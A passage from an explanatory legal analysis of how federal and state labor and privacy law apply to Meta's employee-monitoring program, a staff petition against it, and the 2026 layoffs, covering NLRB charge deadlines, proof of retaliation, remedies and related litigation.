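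Carey's August memo, GC 26-04, lists precedents for the Board to reconsider. It does not mention monitoring, surveillance or artificial intelligence, but she called the list incomplete, so the omission does not support either side. The Board never adopted Abruzzo's test, so there is no decision on it to overturn, and Carey did not ask the Board to loosen the existing rules on surveillance.

Two items on the list could still affect monitoring in a unionized workplace. Carey intends to challenge *Wendt* (2023), which, according to Davis Wright Tremaine, narrowed employers' defense that a change merely continues a past practice. If Meta's staff had a union and the company restarted MCI, a broader defense would help Meta argue that it did not have to bargain first. Carey also wants to overturn *Endurance Environmental Solutions* (2024), under which a union gives up its right to bargain over a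 subject only if the contract clearly and unmistakably waives it. Without that decision, Meta could more easily rely on a general management-rights clause to introduce new monitoring.

These precedents may take time to change. Jackson Lewis notes that without mandatory submissions, it is unclear how her office will find the cases it needs.

### The Labor Department's reporting rule and AI guidance

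The Labor Department, like the NLRB, has a role in overseeing workplace surveillance. Under the Labor-Management Reporting and Disclosure Act of 1959, employers must file Form LM-10 with the department to report spending on surveillance connected with a labor dispute. They must also report money spent to interfere with employees' right to organize and bargain collectively, but not spending on information solely for use in a legal or arbitration proceeding.

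The labor dispute does not have to involve a union, because the statute's definition includes any controversy over conditions of employment. In her 2022 memo, Abruzzo cited a Labor Department fact sheet that counted the cost of surveillance equipment and the time spent installing it, operating it and analyzing its output.

Abruzzo also tried to make the rule easier to enforce. The Labor Department relies on Board findings, but most NLRB cases settle before the Board makes any. So she told regional offices to propose, in suitable cases, settlement terms committing the employer to file the form. That instruction ended with her memo. The reporting duty remains because it comes from a statute, which only Congress can repeal, but the Labor Department decides how actively to enforce it.

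The department's guidance on AI has much less force. In October 2024 it published *Artificial Intelligence and Worker Well-Being*, which lists voluntary principles and practices for developers and employers. It advised employers to collect only the worker data that a legitimate business purpose requires, be open about their use of AI, and avoid using AI in ways that undermine the right to organize. MCI as first launched would have fit poorly with the advice on limiting data.

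But an employer could ignore the guidance without penalty even when it was new. The department wrote it under President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked on 20 January 2025. The guidance is now useful mainly as a record of what the Biden administration considered good practice, and a Meta employee could not base a legal claim on it.

### State laws that require notice

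Connecticut, Delaware and New York have gone further on disclosure than the NLRB ever did, requiring private employers to notify employees of electronic monitoring whether or not anyone is protesting. New York's law, in force since May 2022, requires employers that monitor email, phone calls or internet use to give each new employee a written notice, obtain an acknowledgment and post the notice where employees can see it. The state attorney general enforces the law, with fines of $500 for a first offense, $1,000 for a second and $3,000 for each later one.

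These laws would do little to restrain a program like MCI. A New York employer can comply by issuing a general statement that it may monitor all electronic communications at any time. It does not have to say that it will use the recordings to train AI models, and employees have no right to refuse. The fines are trivial for a company of Meta's size.

California requires a much more specific notice than New York does. Its consumer privacy law has applied fully to employees' data since 2023. A large employer must tell its staff, at or before collection, what kinds of personal information it gathers, why, and how long it will keep each kind. The notice requirement does not by itself let employees refuse the collection.

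The state's privacy agency added rules that took effect on 1 January 2026. A business must now carry out and document a risk assessment before starting certain high-risk uses of personal information. The rules generally treat processing sensitive information as high-risk, with a limited exception for routine employment purposes such as paying wages. Separate requirements for automated systems that make significant decisions, such as hiring and firing, apply from January 2027. Those requirements would not cover MCI if Meta keeps its promise to use the data only for training.

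The risk-assessment rule may already apply to MCI, which Meta launched almost four months after the rule took effect. The petitioners warned that the tool would capture Social Security numbers and health information, which California law treats as sensitive. If the rule does apply, Meta needed a documented assessment before it began recording its California staff. Bosworth told employees that the program had passed a privacy review, but Meta has not published a review that would show whether the program met the state's standard.

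## From a charge to a remedy if Meta retaliates

An engineer whom Meta punished for signing the petition could not sue the company under the Act. Congress left enforcement to the NLRB, so she would have to file a charge with the agency, which would decide whether to pursue her case. If Meta told her on 20 May 2026 that it was laying her off, she probably had to file by 20 November.

### The six-month limit

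Under Section 10(b), the agency cannot issue a complaint about anything that happened more than six months before someone filed the charge and served a copy on the employer. The regional office usually sends the copy, but the person who files is responsible for making sure it goes out in time.

Meta gave notice in May but kept people on the payroll until 22 July or later, as Wiessner reported for Reuters, so the six months for filing a charge could start at either point. In *Postal Service Marina Mail Processing Center* (1984), the Board held that the six months begin when the employer makes a final decision to dismiss someone and tells her, even if she keeps her job for a while. That makes the deadline 20 November 2026. A laid-off signer who missed it could argue for 22 January 2027, counting from the first departures, but she would probably lose.

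A claim can sometimes proceed after the six-month deadline. If Meta deliberately hid facts that an employee needed, the six months may start only when she learns them or should have. A growing suspicion that the petition was the reason Meta acted against her usually doesn't extend the deadline. The agency can also add a late allegation to a timely charge if the two are closely related in their facts and legal theory.

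Each new violation has its own six-month filing deadline. In *NLRB Charge Cover Letter*, Gjovik (2026), whom Apple fired in 2021, accused the company of more recent violations, including unlawful surveillance and breach of a settlement. Likewise, a Meta petition signer who kept her job in May but received a retaliatory performance rating in December would have until June 2027 to file a charge over the rating.

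### The regional office's decision

Filing a charge is free and does not require a lawyer. The form requires only a short description. Faegre Drinker's *Sixth Circuit Rules against NLRB's Cemex Decision, and Other Key Labor Developments* (2026) describes the procedure after filing, which Acting General Counsel Cowen introduced and Carey has kept. The employee must submit initial evidence, such as a timeline, a list of witnesses and any documents, within two weeks of filing. The charge then waits until a Board agent, the staff member who investigates, has time for it.

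Two weeks is little time for someone who has just lost her job. According to Meta's court filings, the people it laid off lost access to its systems on 20 May, so they could no longer look up old threads or managers' messages. A signer who expects retaliation should keep her own dated notes of what managers said about the petition and who heard it, without copying confidential files.

The agent takes sworn statements and asks the employer for its side. Section 8(a)(4) bars employers from punishing anyone for filing a charge or giving evidence, which protects colleagues who agree to be witnesses.

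The regional director then decides whether the charge has merit. In recent years regional offices have found merit in about two in five charges. If the director dismisses the charge, the employee can appeal to the General Counsel's office in Washington, but no further. The Act gives the General Counsel "final authority" over whether to issue a complaint. The Supreme Court confirmed in *NLRB v. United Food & Commercial Workers Union, Local 23* (1987) that courts cannot review a refusal, so even a charge backed by good evidence can end without a judge reviewing it.

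### How long a case takes

If a case reaches a hearing, the General Counsel's lawyers argue it at public expense. The two sides exchange little evidence beforehand, unlike in a normal civil lawsuit. Ogletree Deakins' *The Practical NLRB Advisor* (2026), a newsletter from a law firm that represents employers, calls this "adjudication by surprise". The limited exchange can also hurt employees, although the General Counsel's lawyers can subpoena documents for the hearing.

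Even after losing before the Board, Meta would face no penalty for waiting until an appeals court enforced the order.

The NLRB has long said it typically takes 7 to 14 weeks to decide whether a charge has merit, but the time has varied much more in Meta's cases. NLRB's *Meta* (2024) shows that the Fort Worth office dismissed a retaliation charge from Austin after 23 days, while the Seattle case took 14 months.

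Carey has moved about 3,500 pending cases from the busiest regional offices to ones with more capacity, according to Ogletree Deakins, which calls the backlog historic. The full backlog is larger, since that figure counts only transferred cases. The transfers came from offices including Manhattan and Fort Worth, but not Oakland or Seattle, which handle charges from Silicon Valley and from Meta's offices in Washington state. Cases already under investigation stayed at their original offices.

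The later stages can take years. In the St. Anthony Community Hospital case, the Board ruled in March 2026 on an appeal from a judge's June 2022 decision. The Board lacked a quorum for much of 2025, but that explains only part of the 45-month wait.

### Has anyone filed over MCI?

No public record connects a charge to MCI or the petition, but two charges from 2026 could concern them. One is the surveillance case the NLRB opened in Bellevue in May. The other is a retaliation case from Palo Alto. NLRB's *Meta* (2026) shows that an individual filed it on 30 July, alleging that Meta had punished someone for concerted activity. The case was still open in late August.

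The timing fits a complaint about the May layoffs, since the first departures took effect eight days before that charge. But the docket gives no facts, and Meta employees also filed charges before MCI existed, including a Bellevue case on the NLRB's site from February 2026, two months before Meta announced the program. Anyone can request a copy of the charge under the Freedom of Information Act, which would probably show what it is about.

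If the Palo Alto charge concerns the petition, it could help other signers. The person who filed it could ask to add closely related dismissals, even though the deadline for a new charge has passed.

### Proving why Meta acted

Most retaliation cases depend on the employer's motive. The Board's test comes from *Wright Line* (1980), and the Supreme Court approved it in *NLRB v. Transportation Management Corp.* (1983). The General Counsel must first prove four things:

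1. The employee took part in protected activity.
2. The employer knew about it.
3. The employer was hostile to it.
4. That hostility was a motivating reason for the punishment.

The employer can still win by proving that it would have done the same thing anyway. Showing that a good reason existed is not enough. The defense fails if the stated reason is false or the employer did not actually rely on it.

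A signer could easily prove the first element. The second is a little harder, because a public list of names shows that Meta could have known who signed but doesn't show that the person who chose her for the layoff knew. A message from her manager about the petition would be better evidence.

Many cases would fail because the employee could not prove hostility to the protected activity. Bosworth's blunt answer about opting out shows that he was unwilling to change the program, not that he wanted to punish critics. Direct threats are rare, so the Board also considers indirect evidence such as suspicious timing, a sudden departure from normal practice, or harsher treatment than others received for the same conduct. That evidence must be tied to the particular dismissal. In *Tschiggfrie Properties* (2019), the Board said that an employer's general hostility to protected activity does not always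 prove why it fired one person.

Meta began the layoffs eight days after the flyers appeared, but the timing is less suspicious than it looks because the company had announced the cuts in April and a reduction of 8,000 people takes time to prepare. If Meta could show that an engineer was on the layoff list before 12 May, the petition could not be the reason she was chosen. Her earlier complaints about MCI on internal platforms might be the reason, and they could support a charge if they were concerted.

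Two hypothetical engineers signed the petition on 13 May. The first had strong ratings, and her manager told her that the petition was "a career mistake". Meta added her to the list on 18 May and kept a colleague with the same job and weaker ratings. She has a strong case. The second worked on a team that Meta eliminated entirely, including the people who had not signed. He would probably lose even if his manager had made the same remark, because Meta would have cut his job whether or not he signed.

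The Board applied *Wright Line* in the employer's favor in March. Bloomberg Law's *New Labor Board Backs Hospital Firing Despite Protected Activity* (2026) reports that St. Anthony Community Hospital in New York had fired Andrea Roe, a radiology technician who took part in a union drive. Administrative law judge Benjamin Green found that the hospital's reasons were a pretext. The Board's Republican members reversed that finding because they found that the hospital would have fired Roe regardless of her union role. The decision didn't change the test, but it shows that an employee can win before the judge and still lose at the Board on the second half of *Wright Line*.

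### What the layoff numbers could show

A signer might also look for evidence of retaliation in the overall pattern of layoffs. Suppose 1,500 people had signed before Meta chose whom to cut, and Meta chose 10% of its staff at random. About 150 signers would lose their jobs. The number would typically vary from 150 by about 12, the standard deviation, which is the square root of 1,500 × 0.1 × 0.9. In 95 of 100 such layoffs, Meta would cut between about 127 and 173 signers.

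If the real number were 200, it would be more than four standard deviations above the average. Chance alone would produce a number that high only about once in 50,000 rounds of layoffs. That would be a good reason to investigate, but it would not prove retaliation, because Meta did not choose at random.

Layoff rates could differ by team, for example. If 1,000 of the signers worked on teams that Meta cut by 15% and the other 500 on teams that it cut by 10%, the expected number of signers laid off would be 150 plus 50, or 200, even if nobody had looked at the petition. This is a realistic possibility because most of the early signers were software engineers, so they were not spread evenly across the company.

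Many people may also have signed after the layoffs. The petition had passed 1,500 signatures by early June, but the number on 20 May is not public. Someone who signed on 25 May cannot have lost her job for signing. People who had just learned they were losing their jobs had a new grievance and less to fear, so the layoffs could have led them to sign.

A fairer comparison would match only the people who had signed before Meta finished its list with colleagues on the same team, at the same level and with similar ratings. Meta has that information, but the signers don't. An unexplained gap would be useful circumstantial evidence, though the General Counsel would still have to prove that Meta knew about the signatures and was hostile to them.

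A total close to 150 would not rule out retaliation either. If Meta had singled out ten organizers and chosen everyone else at random, the expected total would rise by only nine, less than one standard deviation.

### The lawsuit over AI and the layoffs

Twenty-six Meta employees sued anonymously in federal court in California on 13 July 2026 over the same layoffs, but on different legal grounds. All had taken protected leave and had asked for or received disability accommodations, according to *26 Meta employees sue, alleging AI-driven layoff picks hit workers* (Ortutay and Olson, 2026). They allege that Meta used AI tools to score and rank staff, and that people's scores fell while they were away because the company did not pause the tools or adjust for leave.

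*Judge won't block Meta layoffs over AI discrimination claims* (Sellers, 2026) lists the systems named in the complaint, including an internal assistant called Metamate, "second brain" agents trained on employees' own messages and documents, and dashboards showing how much each person used AI. The complaint also describes a productivity score based on keystrokes, mouse activity, screen content, browser history and email. MCI collects similar data, but news reports of the complaint do not identify it as the source, and Meta had announced MCI only 29 days before the layoff notices. If the plaintiffs proved that MCI data fed the score, they would also show that Meta broke its promise to use the data only for training.

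The complaint has 21 claims under laws on family and medical leave, disability, pregnancy and sex discrimination, and under similar state laws. The plaintiffs argue in part that counting leave as poor performance hurts women more than men, because women take more pregnancy and caregiving leave. Under this theory, known as disparate impact, a neutral practice can be illegal even if the employer did not intend to discriminate. By August the plaintiffs were pressing 25 claims, according to MLex's *Laid-off Meta employees file reply backing injunction in US case* (2026).

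Meta denies that AI chose anyone. Linh Doan, a human resources director, said in a declaration that business leaders made the decisions using documented criteria such as job level, past ratings, tenure, location and skills. If Meta relied on these criteria in an NLRB case, it would have to show that they actually led to the particular signer's dismissal. If it gave the NLRB a different explanation than it gave the court, the Board could treat the change as a sign of pretext.

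On 17 July, Judge William Orrick refused to pause the layoffs. He found that the case raised "serious questions" but that arbitration could later make up for most of the harm, including lost pay, insurance and stock. He was more concerned about four plaintiffs on work visas sponsored by Meta, who would have up to 60 days to find a new sponsor, change their status or leave the country. Manatt's *Employees Sue Meta Over Alleged AI-Selected Termination* reports that he ordered the company to explain how it had selected them.

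At the next hearing, on 24 August, Orrick said the plaintiffs were unlikely to win a preliminary injunction, a longer-lasting order that would preserve their jobs and benefits. According to Miller (2026), in *US judge skeptical of Meta workers' AI layoff claims, points to arbitration*, the evidence so far had not persuaded the judge that they would probably win, and he thought their claims, including a request for an independent audit of the layoffs, belonged in arbitration. As of early December, there were no reports of a later ruling.

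The suit is not a claim under the Act because the plaintiffs do not allege that Meta punished them for acting with colleagues. Medical leave is an individual right, and an employee who takes it normally acts for herself. The plaintiffs could not have added a Section 7 claim anyway, because the Supreme Court held in *San Diego Building Trades Council v. Garmon* (1959) that courts must generally leave such disputes to the NLRB. But the leave and disability laws also protect the managers among the plaintiffs, whom the Act would probably exclude as supervisors.

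Meta's agreements require employees to bring workplace claims one by one before a private arbitrator. Carlton Fields' *Lawsuit Challenges Meta's Use of Artificial Intelligence to Make Layoff Decisions* describes these proceedings as confidential. The plaintiffs in that lawsuit reached a court only through an exception for temporary orders. But an arbitration agreement cannot stop an employee from filing an NLRB charge, and if the agency prosecutes, the hearing is public. An employee who signed the petition and had also been on leave could have used both routes.

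### What an employee gets if she wins

The Board usually remedies an unlawful dismissal by ordering the employer to offer the employee her old job and pay what she lost, with interest. The employer must also remove the dismissal from her record and post a notice, normally for 60 days, promising not to repeat the violation. The Board cannot fine the employer or award punitive damages, because the Supreme Court held in *Republic Steel Corp. v. NLRB* (1940) that the Act allows the Board to repair harm but not to punish.

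Back pay is what the employee would have earned at Meta minus what she earned elsewhere, and she must make a reasonable effort to find other work. Suppose Meta unlawfully fired an engineer on $200,000 a year. She is out of work for six months, then earns $180,000 a year elsewhere for 18 months until Meta takes her back. She would receive $100,000 for the first period and $30,000 for the second, plus interest and any bonus or stock she can prove she would have received. If she had found an equally well-paid job within a week, Meta would owe her almost nothing. These sums are too small to deter a company of Meta's size, though the publicity might deter it.

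Engineers on work visas could get even less. In *Sure-Tan* (1984), the Supreme Court confirmed that the Act covers workers regardless of immigration status, but it also held that they get no back pay for any period when they are not legally entitled to be in the United States and work there. An engineer who has to leave the country after losing her job could therefore lose much of her back pay.

The Board tried to widen these remedies in *Thryv, Inc.* (2022) by requiring employers to also compensate employees for other direct or foreseeable financial harm. Taft gives credit card interest, late fees and the loss of a home or car as examples. For the fired engineer, the harm might include a penalty for breaking a lease or the cost of replacing her health insurance.

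The appeals courts disagree about whether the Board has this power. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, upheld the wider remedy. The Fifth and Sixth Circuits rejected it, as did the Third Circuit in a 2024 Starbucks case. As of August 2026, the Supreme Court had declined to resolve the conflict. Meta could appeal in the Fifth Circuit because it does business in Texas, so even a California employee cannot be sure of receiving this money. Taft also expects the current Board to overrule *Thryv*.

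### Getting the job back sooner

Section 10(j) offers a faster remedy in a few cases. After the agency issues a complaint, the Board can ask a federal court to order temporary reinstatement while the case continues. An employee cannot ask the court for this order herself.

In *Starbucks Corp. v. McKinney* (2024), the Supreme Court made these orders harder to get. Some courts had required the agency to show little more than a plausible case. The agency must now meet the ordinary test for a preliminary injunction, which includes showing that it will probably win and that waiting would cause harm that a later order could not repair.

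Orrick reasoned similarly when he treated lost pay and insurance as repairable. The NLRB would have to rely on a different kind of harm, such as a protest collapsing because employees saw its organizers lose their jobs. That argument would be stronger if Meta had fired the petition's authors in May, while employees were still deciding whether to sign, than if it fired one of the 1,800 signers.

### Constitutional attacks on the agency

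Employers have tried to stop NLRB cases by arguing that the agency's structure is unconstitutional. In August 2025 the Fifth Circuit upheld orders blocking cases against SpaceX and two other companies. The court thought the law probably gave Board members and administrative law judges too much protection from removal by the president.

*Trump v. Slaughter*, the 2026 Supreme Court decision on presidential removal, supports employers' view of the law but may have made the removal argument less useful for delaying cases. Aimbridge, a hotel company, had used that argument to win an order blocking a case against it. According to Ogletree Deakins, a Texas judge lifted the order on 27 July 2026, reasoning that *Slaughter* had in effect deleted the unconstitutional protection against removal and left the rest of the Act in force, so the case could go ahead. Other courts may not agree, but Meta would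 now find it harder to use the same argument for delay.

Employers still have other arguments. Ogletree Deakins suggests that a court could strike down the whole Act if it decided that Congress would not have passed it without independent Board members. That is unlikely because the Act provides that the rest should survive if one part is struck down. The firm also objects that members whom the president can fire at will are not neutral judges. This is a serious concern for employees too, since a president could remove members for ruling against a favored company.

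The jury argument is connected to *Thryv*. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission could not impose fines for fraud through its own judges, because the accused had a right to a jury. The Court had rejected a similar claim against the NLRB in *NLRB v. Jones & Laughlin Steel Corp.* (1937), but that case involved reinstatement and back pay. The more the Board's remedies resemble ordinary damages, the stronger the case for a jury. Dropping *Thryv* might therefore make the rest of the system easier to defend.

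In *Brown-Forman*, decided in March 2026, the Sixth Circuit refused to apply a 2023 Board rule on union recognition because the Board had announced a general policy in a single case without tying it closely enough to the facts. The Board has made almost all its law through individual cases, so the law firm Faegre Drinker advises employers to raise the decision whenever a charge depends on a rule made this way. The decision binds courts only in Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee, and the Board has asked the full court to reconsider it. *Wright Line* also began as a rule in a single case, but it is much safer from this challenge because the Supreme Court has approved it.

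### State attempts to fill the gap

While the NLRB lacked a quorum in 2025, New York and California passed laws allowing their own labor boards to hear cases it was not handling. California's law would have let private-sector workers turn to the state's Public Employment Relations Board when, among other things, the NLRB took too long.

The NLRB sued both states, and Amazon also challenged New York's law. Federal judges blocked both laws in late 2025 under the *Garmon* principle, which bars states from regulating conduct that the Act arguably protects or prohibits, even if the NLRB is slow to act. A Meta employee who has waited a year for an investigator therefore cannot count on taking the charge to California state authorities instead.

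State laws with a different purpose may still help. California forbids employers to retaliate against employees who report, even to their own managers, what they reasonably believe is a violation of law. An engineer who told Meta that MCI violated the state's privacy statute might be protected even if she complained alone. The privacy statute also bars retaliation against employees who exercise their rights under it, such as the right to ask what data the company holds about them. She could bring a whistleblower claim without waiting for the General Counsel to act, although she would probably have to arbitrate it under her agreement with Meta.
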